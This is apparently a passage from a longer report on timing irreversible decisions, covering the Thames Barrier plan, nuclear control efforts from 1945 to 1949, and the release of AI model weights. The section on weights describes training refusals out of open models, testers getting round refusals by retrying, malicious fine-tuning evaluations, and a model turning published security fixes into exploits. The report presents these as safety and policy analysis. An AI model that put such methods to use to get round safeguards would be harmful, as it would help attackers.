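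The agency sometimes closes the gates as a precaution because it isn't sure how high a tide will be. The plan's calculation assumes that by 2040 every forecast of a high tide will be accurate to within 20 cm. In 2021 almost all of them were. If the rest don't improve, unnecessary closures will use up part of the allowance of 50, and the agency may have to raise the walls even sooner.

For the walls downstream, the baseline for storm tides was lower in the new data than in the original plan. By itself, this more than offset the higher projection. The 2021 review suggested that the agency might be able to raise these walls later than 2040, and that the 2070 date for the barrier was unlikely to change. The agency kept both dates.

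The decision on the barrier moved earlier for a different reason. A new or upgraded barrier still had to be working by 2070, but the Environment Agency now wanted 30 years between decision and operation, rather than the original 20, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. The agency had also become less sure which option to choose. In 2012 it favoured either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, but by 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options had moved closer together, so it kept all of them open. It plans to reassess them by 2030.

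The agency made a similar correction downstream, raising the time it allowed for planning the higher walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The deadline for finishing the walls was still 2040. Even if construction took no time, planners would have to start between 2025 and 2030, whereas under the old assumption they could have waited until 2035.

The revision shows the method working fairly well. The agency found errors in some of its dates decades before those dates arrived, and it could correct them without demolishing anything. But the barrier's decision date moved earlier mainly because officials had underestimated how long their own work would take, not because of the climate. None of the ten indicators directly measures how long that work takes.

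### The barrier may wear out first

The next scheduled review, the 15-year monitoring review, came out three years later. On 6 August 2026 the Environment Agency added a non-technical summary of it to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), its online collection of documents about the plan.

In the same month, the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, attributes this to the gates being used more often than the agency had anticipated. A replacement could take up to 30 years to build. The agency's director for flood risk told the newspaper only that the agency was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

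If the officials are right, the 2040 deadline for a decision is probably too late. With a lead time of 30 years, a barrier that has to work by 2060 needs a decision by 2030. One that has to work by 2050 needed a decision by 2020, three years before the agency set the new deadline. Deciding in 2040 would be early enough only if the present barrier lasted until 2060 and the agency replaced it in 20 years, as it originally assumed.

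The history of the present barrier makes 30 years look realistic. Pressure to build it began after the flood of 1953, and the government chose the site in the late 1960s. The decisions took about twenty years in all, and construction took another ten, from 1974 until the Queen opened the barrier in 1984.

The officials' warning also shows a weakness in how the plan dated the barrier's tipping point. The agency expected the barrier to become inadequate in 2070 because the sea would be too high for it by then, but the machinery can wear out sooner. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that heavier use has accelerated the barrier's deterioration. A measure can reach its tipping point in several ways, so a planner has to date the earliest one.

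Both accounts of the newspaper's report also say that closures may reach 50 a year by 2035. That would be 15 years before the higher upstream walls are due. The agency could reduce the number by ending closures for smaller river floods, which it already planned to do by 2035. But this would increase the flood risk in parts of west London, where communities would need other protection.

### Money and landowners

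The agency can spot a problem in time but be unable to act on it. It maintains only 12% of the more than 3,000 fixed defences on the estuary, or 39% by length. Other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. In London, an 1879 Act allows the agency to maintain a neglected defence to a specified level and recover the cost from its owner. Elsewhere on the estuary, it has no express power to make owners do maintenance work.

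According to Rosanes, some people inside the agency doubt that it can raise the upstream walls as planned, because so many landowners would have to take part. If the walls are late, the agency will have to keep closing the barrier's gates more often, which will wear the barrier out faster. One missed step in a pathway can therefore bring forward the deadline for the next.

Funding is also a problem. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole programme from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, including replacing the barrier. The estimate has risen by around 50% since 2012, partly because of inflation and partly because defences are deteriorating faster than expected. The officials who spoke to the Financial Times thought a new barrier alone could cost at least £20 billion, compared with earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion, and nobody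 has settled how to pay for it.

A deadline can be useful even without a budget, because ministers can see what they risk by delaying and councils can protect sites in the meantime. But moving the deadline from 2050 to 2040 does not oblige a government to decide in 2040, and the agency cannot build a £20 billion barrier by itself.

### From sea level to faster technologies

Researchers have also proposed adaptive planning for new technology. In *Dynamic adaptive policymaking for the sustainable city* (2017), Vincent Marchau and Warren Walker, one of the four people behind the 2013 method, applied a related approach to automated taxis. Uncertainty about public acceptance, liability and privacy was holding such taxis back. They suggested that a large city take some actions immediately and prepare a framework for later ones, adapting it as the city gained experience. The study shows how officials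 could write such a plan, but because the city was hypothetical, it cannot show whether a real one would carry the plan out.

Planners using pathways for AI would have to review them far more often. At the recent rate, the sea at Southend rises by about 18 mm between five-year reviews, which is less than 4% of the roughly 50 cm by which the upstream walls will need to be raised. By contrast, the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, on the estimates that Barnett collected. Even at a factor of 3, it would fall 243-fold in five years. To keep it from more than halving between reviews, regulators would have to hold one about every seven and a half months on the slow estimate and every two months on the fast one.

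Reviews also take time. The agency published its monitoring findings in February 2021 and intended to update the plan in 2022, but the new version came out in April 2023. The delay did little harm to a plan with deadlines in 2040 and 2050, but over two years the computation needed to train the model would fall ninefold, again on the slow estimate.

Holding reviews more often would not make the responses faster. Where the lead time is longer than the likely warning, officials would have to prepare part of the response in advance, as the agency does when it secures land for barriers it may never build. Similarly, governments could have chipmakers build location tracking into their chips before deciding whether to use it.

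AI also has no single measurement comparable to sea level. The sea has to rise by 30 cm before it can rise by 50, so planners know which defence will fail next. AI systems could become dangerously persuasive before they are good at much else, as in one of Kokotajlo's examples, or they could become good at AI research first. A pathway for AI would need a separate set of measures for each possibility, and someone would have to notice which one was happening. Total computation is easy to count, but it may not indicate the order in which dangerous abilities will appear.

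Someone also needs the power to act on the warning. On the Thames, one agency monitors the estuary, publishes the deadlines and operates the barrier, but it still depends on thousands of decisions by landowners and a major decision by ministers. A pathway for AI would have to specify, before the trigger is reached, who can order each step and who will pay for it, because a period of rapid change may be too short to settle either question.

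## International control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1949

The planners on the Thames can correct a wrong date decades before it matters. The people who tried to put nuclear weapons under international control had about four years, from the first use of the bomb in August 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, and official American forecasts had predicted a later Soviet test. Several of them recorded at the time which option they expected to close and what would close it, so their attempt is a good test of whether people can recognise that an option is closing before it is gone.

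### A warning before the first explosion

In June 1945, before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, seven scientists at the University of Chicago wrote to the American government about what would happen afterwards. All seven worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that without an effective agreement an arms race would start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. It estimated that other nations might then take three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

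The committee reached this view by asking what could keep the bomb an American monopoly. It expected secrecy to fail within a few years, because Russian physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and the project's own scientists would soon scatter to universities. It also expected buying up the world's uranium to fail. Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land, and the committee thought it rash to count on there being no large reserves there.

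The committee tied the start of the arms race to the first demonstration of the bomb, which the American government controlled. It recommended showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, then offering to renounce it if other nations would join in supervising it. If the government thought an agreement unlikely, the committee recommended hiding the weapon for as long as possible, since rivals would join the race more reluctantly while they had to guess whether a bomb would work. A surprise attack on Japan therefore looked unwise whether or not an agreement was likely. The committee admitted that hiding the bomb might throw away the American lead if the public would not pay for further work without a demonstration.

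Five days later, a separate group of advisers, the Scientific Panel (1945), recommended that the government tell Russia, France and China about the work before using the bomb, and invite their suggestions for cooperation. On 21 June the committee that advised President Truman on the bomb reviewed its earlier conclusions and reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using it, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

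The Chicago scientists probably overestimated the importance of the bomb's first demonstration in starting an arms race. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) gives 1943 as the presumed start of the Soviet project. A RAND study quoted in TIME's *Russian Manhattan Project* concluded that the Soviets seemed convinced, long before the first American test, that atomic weapons were worth pursuing. Hiroshima must have helped them by showing that a bomb would work, but keeping the bomb secret would hardly have kept them out of the race.

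### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control. Its five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific leader of the Manhattan Project. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) doubted that inspectors could catch nations that cheated. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own all material that could be used to make a bomb and release small amounts for peaceful use.

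This would have required the United States to share knowledge that it could not take back if the agreement collapsed. Oppenheimer and the other consultants acknowledged that this knowledge was part of the American monopoly, and that passing any of it to another nation could speed up a rival effort.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had served presidents since the First World War, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the delegates on 14 June that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He had changed the consultants' scheme so that the Soviet Union could not use its Security Council veto to protect itself from the new authority. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which tells the story from the Soviet side, explains that the authority would have decided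 by majority vote and that the United States clearly held the majority. Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, rejected the plan on 24 July.

The order of the steps was another obstacle. According to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), which also appears as *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the Soviets would have had to admit intrusive inspectors in return for only a promise that the United States would eventually give up its weapons. Each side would have had to take its irreversible step before it could be sure of the other's.

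On 30 December the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto. The plan was much further from success than the vote suggests, because it could not work without the Soviet Union.

In October 1947 Leo Szilard, one of the seven Chicago scientists, wrote that if the present trend continued for six months, events would more likely than not pass out of the control of the two governments. His forecast of a point of no return shows how hard such forecasts are to check. The six months ended in April 1948 with the talks still going on, and the delegates had no way to observe whether he had been right.

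### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The date of the first Soviet bomb was the closest thing to a measurable deadline, because the bomb would at least end the American monopoly. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the official forecasts of that date using intelligence files. The table compares them with the Chicago scientists' guess, which referred to "other nations" in general.

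| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of the first bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | Three or four years after the first demonstration |
| October 1946 | US intelligence | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | US intelligence | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | US intelligence | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | US intelligence | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 remotely possible |
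| July 1948 | British intelligence | By January 1951 |
| July 1949 | US intelligence | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 earliest |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and 23 days after Hiroshima. In a memorandum to Truman of 6 July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter had called mid-1953 "the most probable date" and mid-1950 the earliest that was even "remotely possible". The mid-1953 date, which later writers often cite, was almost four years too late, and the mid-1950 date was ten months too late.

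Hillenkoetter later defended his forecast by using the earlier of his two dates. At a congressional hearing in October 1949, he told the committee that the error was only "a few months", which is roughly true if one counts from mid-1950, his earliest date. The chairman then read out the date Hillenkoetter had called most probable (hearing record reproduced in Burr 2009). A forecaster who gives both an earliest and a most probable date should say beforehand which one to plan around.

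The analysts took much of their timetable from the American project. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small test reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to their first bomb test, so the analysts counted 31 months from June 1947 and called the resulting date, January 1950, the "absolute lower limit". They assumed that the Soviets could not work faster than the Americans had, although the Soviets knew that a bomb was possible and could read what the Americans had published.

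They also thought that the Soviets were short of uranium. The Chicago scientists had refused to rely on this assumption, and the CIA had good evidence against it. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States made between 3 and 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme. The analysts calculated from these shipments that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But at that rate, the supply of Soviet uranium they had estimated from pre-war geological surveys would have lasted less than four years. They kept the estimate and discounted the evidence from the calcium shipments. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

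Spying accounts for some of the error. Burr writes that intelligence from the American programme saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it they might have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, so mid-1950 would have been a reasonable earliest date, but mid-1953 would still have been too late. As late as 1950, CIA analysts believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

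According to a State Department note attached to the July 1949 forecast, military planners used these forecasts and wanted to be on the safe side, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. Mid-1950 was therefore meant to be a cautious date. In October 1949, the CIA concluded that the Soviets must have had a production reactor running since about October 1948, nine months before the forecast. Planning for the earliest date in a forecast only helps if that date is early enough, and these analysts had allowed for fast Soviet progress but much less for the possibility that they were wrong about the uranium.

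Some forecasters were slow to learn of the Soviet test. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris on 3 September. According to Burr, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb in a paper produced on 20 September. Truman announced the explosion three days later.

### How much waiting seemed to be worth

Suppose that a control authority had to be working before the first Soviet test, and that governments needed two years to set it up. The memorandum of July 1948 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the test, so a planner who relied on that date would have thought the decision could wait until mid-1951. On the memorandum's earliest date, mid-1950, governments had to decide immediately. The Soviets actually tested in August 1949, so the deadline had passed in August 1947, eleven months before the memorandum. The planner would also have seen advantages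 in delay. The United States was adding to its stock of bombs, and Hillenkoetter expected the Soviets to have at most 20 by 1955 if they succeeded in 1953, or 50 if they succeeded in 1950. A few more years of monopoly would have seemed to improve the American bargaining position at little risk.

It is harder to show that anybody in power reasoned this way. RallyPoint's *Truman announces Soviets have exploded a nuclear device* describes the monopoly as an asset that Truman valued, and says that most officials expected a vast numerical lead by the time the Soviets caught up. This fits the forecasts, but the article is a popular account that wrongly credits seismic instruments, rather than aircraft, with detecting the test. The theory also has a timing problem, because Gromyko rejected Baruch's plan three months before the first of the intelligence forecasts. The mistaken forecasts therefore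 did not cause the original deadlock, though they may have discouraged later concessions.

The Soviet test also may not have ended the chance for international control, though Signore Galilei's essay treats it as the moment when that chance effectively ended. The test broke the American monopoly, and Burr counts it among the reasons for NSC 68, an American policy paper of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. But the diplomatic positions barely changed. In the New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held*, a dispatch published days after Truman announced the test, a State Department official doubted that a new Soviet call for atomic control meant any change in Soviet opposition to full control. If the Soviets were as unwilling in 1946 as in 1949, there was no chance of agreement for the test to end.

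### Was an agreement ever available?

Political scientists study moments like this as possible critical junctures. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) describes these as brief phases of flux that interrupt long periods of institutional stability, when more dramatic change is possible and people's choices have lasting effects. In their view, the key characteristic of a critical juncture is contingency, meaning that events could have gone another way, and an analyst can establish this only by reasoning about what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

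In practice this means asking whether the people involved had other outcomes available to them, and whether those outcomes would have lasted. Work on the constitutions of Brazil and South Africa, for instance, argues both that the drafters had plausible alternatives and that those alternatives would have produced very different tax systems. Unless both conditions hold, a period may look decisive only because something dramatic happened in it. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* complains that researchers who call an event a critical juncture for some outcome often leave it unclear what they mean. Here the outcome has to be a working system of international control, so it isn't enough to show that a different speech would have produced friendlier talks.

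The American government clearly had alternatives. It could have told the Soviets about the bomb before using it, as the Scientific Panel advised, or offered the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme without Baruch's changes. The dispute is about whether Stalin would have agreed to international control. Franck and colleagues had written that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, stood in the way of an agreement. The Nuclear Museum, in its introduction to Acheson's covering letter of March 1946, likewise calls the Acheson-Lilienthal report an opportunity to avoid an arms race, and notes that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's modified version. On this view, a better offer might have succeeded.

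Soviet documents give this hope little support. The Digital Archive's collection of Soviet papers, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but notes that they did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin's doubts about this plan do not prove that he would have refused every other. But he had decided in 1945 to push for a bomb of his own, and the claim that he would have stopped for a milder American proposal needs evidence that he was willing to. Concessions on the veto would have removed his stated objection, but that may not have been his main one.

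An agreement would also have had to last, and Franck and colleagues saw that a nation with a stock of nuclear material could break away and quickly turn it into bombs. They proposed diluting the material so that purifying it again would require a process that took two or three years to develop. That delay would have given enough warning only if the other nations could agree on a response within it. Those running the scheme would also have had to find every uranium mine in the Soviet Union. International staff with a right of entry would have known more than the CIA did in 1947, but they would have been searching a police state that had strong reasons to conceal some of its deposits.

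*Critical junctures* (Capoccia, 2016) includes near misses, changes that almost happened, among the patterns worth studying. It is doubtful that the atomic negotiations were a near miss, because there is no proof that the Soviet Union would have accepted an agreement, and it is doubtful that either side would have kept to one. This also weakens the charge that American officials wasted four years, since they may have had no opportunity to waste. The scientists saw the danger before the first bomb exploded, and their rough guess at the timing was better than the official forecasts, but neither fact shows that governments could have reached a workable agreement. A planner who is told that time to reach an agreement is running out should ask for evidence that the other party would accept one.

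Support at home can also be misleading. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing other technologies. They found that radical control schemes can win broad support that turns out to be "tenuous and cynical". Governments may endorse a plan because they expect someone else to reject it.

The failure left smaller options open. The United Nations dissolved its commission in 1952, but in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had much weaker powers and used partial measures to limit the spread of weapons. Signore Galilei, writing about superintelligent AI, concludes that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. One case is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it is a good reason to check which options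 remain when a larger one is no longer available.

BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that other technologies may be harder to govern than nuclear weapons. The world had seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities before negotiations began, whereas a future technology may cause no such visible harm before people try to govern it. Without that harm, governments would lack one source of political will. The delegates of 1946 had that source and still failed, so an AI disaster might not unite governments that wait for one.

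## Publishing model weights

A company can publish a model's weights without anyone else's agreement, whereas the atomic negotiators needed a rival government to agree with them. Once the weights are out, no later treaty will bring the copies back. The decision point is easy to find here because it comes just before the developer uploads the files. Deciding how much to learn before then is harder, because somebody else may publish a similar model in the meantime.

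### What the developer gives up

A computer runs a language model by combining a user's text with the model's billions of weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can do this without contacting the developer. They can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on their own data, using far less computation than the original training took.

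Publishing a model's weights weakens or removes most of the developer's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who can change the weights can often train the refusals away. Other safeguards, such as software that screens requests and staff who ban abusive users, work only when people use the model through the developer's servers. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these server-based safeguards when they publish the weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, occasionally refused hacking tasks from the institute's testers, who got round the refusals by trying again a few times.

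Under staged access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets a few testers use the model, then admits more people as it learns. It can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow way around the safeguards should not be enough to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. The government could reverse the order later, but it could not have recalled the weights if Anthropic had published them.

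Staged access is not perfectly reversible either. Competitors can train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation, and the developer cannot take those answers back. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that a White House official claimed the Chinese company Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model partly in this way. But distillation takes work and may only partly copy a model's abilities, whereas publishing the weights gives others the whole model at once.

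### The value of waiting

Economists worked out how to value this kind of delay in the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when development would permanently destroy it and people might later learn more about its value. They showed that even a risk-neutral planner should demand more from development than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests. Claude Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result and called it the "irreversibility effect". He found that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average choose the irreversible course too often.

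A hypothetical developer with a finished model can release the weights now or wait until a second period. Releasing now yields a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it yields another 100 if the model proves safe, which has a probability of 90%, or a loss of 400 if the model proves harmful. If the developer waits, it gives up the 10 but learns by the second period whether the model is safe, and can then choose to release it only if it is safe.

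| Decision | If safe (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | 110 | −390 | 60 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Waiting is worth 90, which is 30 more than releasing now. The delay alone lowers the value from 60 to 50, but learning the truth raises it to 90, so the option value is 40. A developer who compares releasing now only with never releasing will release, because 60 is more than 0.

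The result depends on the release being irreversible. Suppose the developer could recall every copy as soon as it learned that the model was harmful. Releasing now would then yield the 10 at once, plus 100 if the model is safe, and would lose nothing if it is harmful. The expected value would be 100, which is higher than that of waiting. This is why a developer can reasonably offer a model through its own servers when publishing the weights would be a mistake.

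### When waiting stops paying

The developer may not be the only one able to publish. Suppose a rival will publish an equivalent model anyway with probability q, and that this leaves the gain in the safe case unchanged. If the model is harmful, the developer's restraint then prevents the loss only when the rival holds back too:

value of waiting = 0.9 × 100 − q × 0.1 × 400 = 90 − 40q

Waiting beats releasing now, which is still worth 60, only while q is below 0.75.

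Learning may also be imperfect. Suppose there is no rival, but the developer's tests catch a harmful model only with probability d. They never raise a false alarm, so the developer releases every safe model and also every harmful one that the tests miss:

value of waiting = 0.9 × 100 − (1 − d) × 0.1 × 400 = 50 + 40d

Waiting is now better only if d is above 0.25. Even fairly poor tests are therefore worth waiting for in this example, because the harm is much greater than the benefit of an early release.

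A real developer faces both problems at once, so waiting is worth 50 + 40d(1 − q). If the tests catch 70% of harmful models and the rival has a 70% chance of publishing, either figure alone would justify waiting. Together, they make waiting worth only 58.4, slightly less than releasing now, so a developer who checked the two conditions separately would wrongly choose to wait.

The probability q also depends on what developers expect each other to do. Two developers might each prefer that both wait, but each might publish because it expects the other to. "Someone else will do it anyway" is a claim about a competitor's plans, and it needs evidence, such as a record of earlier releases or an announced release date.

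The example adds up everyone's gains and losses, which a company may not do. Suppose the developer enjoyed all the gains but suffered only a tenth of the harm. Its own expected value would be 96 from releasing now and 90 from waiting, so it would release even with perfect tests and no rival. (Open weights also give much of their benefit to outsiders, so a company might equally publish too little.)

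### OpenAI's tests before gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company examined before the release whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. It also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

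OpenAI's researchers answered the first question by training the model for harmful uses themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them by trial and error, with web access. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. Even after this training, the model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High level. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability.

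The company then ran its biology tests on other existing open models. On most tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models, and reported that their results contributed to the decision to publish.

These were the right questions for an irreversible decision. OpenAI would have learned little about what attackers could do with the weights if it had tested the model only with its refusals in place. It also had better training tools than most attackers, so when it tried and failed to make the model highly dangerous, that was fairly strong evidence that others would fail too, at least for a while. Comparing the model with other open models addressed something like q, since a release adds less harm if people can already download an equivalent.

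But the tests could only use methods that existed in 2025, and copies of the model will still be available when attackers have better methods. A company that hosts a model can test it again next year and withdraw it if the results change. After the weights are published, new tests can still measure the risk, but the company can't withdraw the copies.

Comparison with existing models can also miss a gradual increase in danger. Each developer can truthfully report that its release adds little to what is already public, even though the models available after ten such releases are much more dangerous than those available at the start. A developer could guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed level of danger, as OpenAI did with its High level.

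### How long a closed model gives for learning

When a company releases a powerful model but keeps the weights private, researchers can study what such a model does before anyone can download an equally capable one. Several groups have estimated how long this period lasts.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared open and closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, it identified the best open model available and the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

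This test counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. If the open model must score higher outright, the gap grows to six months. Epoch AI adds that its estimate may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because companies sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost half. Private tests could overstate it, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that may degrade their performance.

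For hacking, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for hacking, dated October 2026, of six to seven months. The evidence supports a gap of several months but doesn't clearly show whether the gap is shrinking.

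Suppose a closed model is released and an equally capable open one follows four to seven months later. If researchers need three months to find out how dangerous the closed model is, they have one to four months left to respond before the open one is released. If they need six, the open model may already be out when they finish. The closed model's developer can start its own tests before releasing it, and this may be the most useful way to gain time.

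Knowing that a model is dangerous helps less if someone else is going to publish an equivalent anyway. In the example, waiting is worth only 50 when q is 1, even with perfect tests. Waiting can still be the better choice if people use the time to reduce the harm. If their preparation reduces the loss from 400 to H, waiting yields 90 − 0.1H. This is more than 60 when H is below 300, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay lets defenders cut the loss by more than a quarter.

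AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for the people who defend computer networks. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. If the gap of four to seven months held, open equivalents would appear between August and November 2026, although AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. Until then, defenders could use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their networks.

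Publishing a fix for a weakness can also give attackers information. In a study in Epoch AI's collection, researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published code of Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need time to deliver a fix to users as well as to write it.

Several months may be enough time to patch a browser but far too little for some other defences. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons, while defending against them would take years at best. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. But if the gap in biology were similar, defenders would have to start work long before the first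 dangerous closed model was released, so its release could not serve as the trigger.

### Monitoring and preparing in American policy

A year before OpenAI's release, the American government had considered whether to restrict open weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA compared three policies: restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time".

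Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's reasons. Open models were changing, and the evidence gave little basis for predicting their capabilities or effects on society. Even with perfect predictions of performance, quantifying the added risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult." The agency acknowledged that it had little insight into future models, and its fact sheet, NTIA (2024), limited its advice against restrictions to systems then available.

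This was a form of waiting that the government could largely reverse, since officials could watch the current models and still restrict the next ones. But each model that developers published in the meantime would stay public. The advice was sound if monitoring would reveal warning signs in models that were not yet very harmful, and if the government could then act before developers published dangerous ones.

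By 2026 the US government was monitoring open models but had done little to limit them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but still well behind the strongest closed American models. CAISI then tested Kimi K3 jointly with the British institute. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 did better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

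Such assessments can warn defenders and inform decisions about later models, but they do not give officials a chance to object before publication. In August 2026 the White House was preparing a voluntary programme for reviewing advanced models. The programme would leave out open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a November Reuters report in The Straits Times, quoted an official who described "strong support" for such models as the administration's long-standing policy.

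The exemption for models with published weights is hard to justify on safety grounds. Reviewing a model before release matters most when nobody can withdraw it afterwards, but the programme would have covered only models that developers could still withdraw. The exemption would also have given companies a small reason to prefer publishing weights, which is irreversible, because they would have avoided the review. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because American companies were competing with cheap Chinese models and the administration wanted American alternatives.

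Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, so the American government could not have controlled q by restricting its own developers. The measures under discussion in November 2026 instead addressed the use of Chinese models. Officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose which ones they used, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Two committee chairs in the House of Representatives wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models. Such rules could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they would do almost nothing about an attacker who had already downloaded a model.

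### What closure could make permanent

In the example, waiting costs only 10. Supporters of open weights have good reasons to think that the true figure is higher. People can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to a supplier, adapt it to their work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Open models can also be much cheaper. One attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. (The saving is the same for an attacker.)

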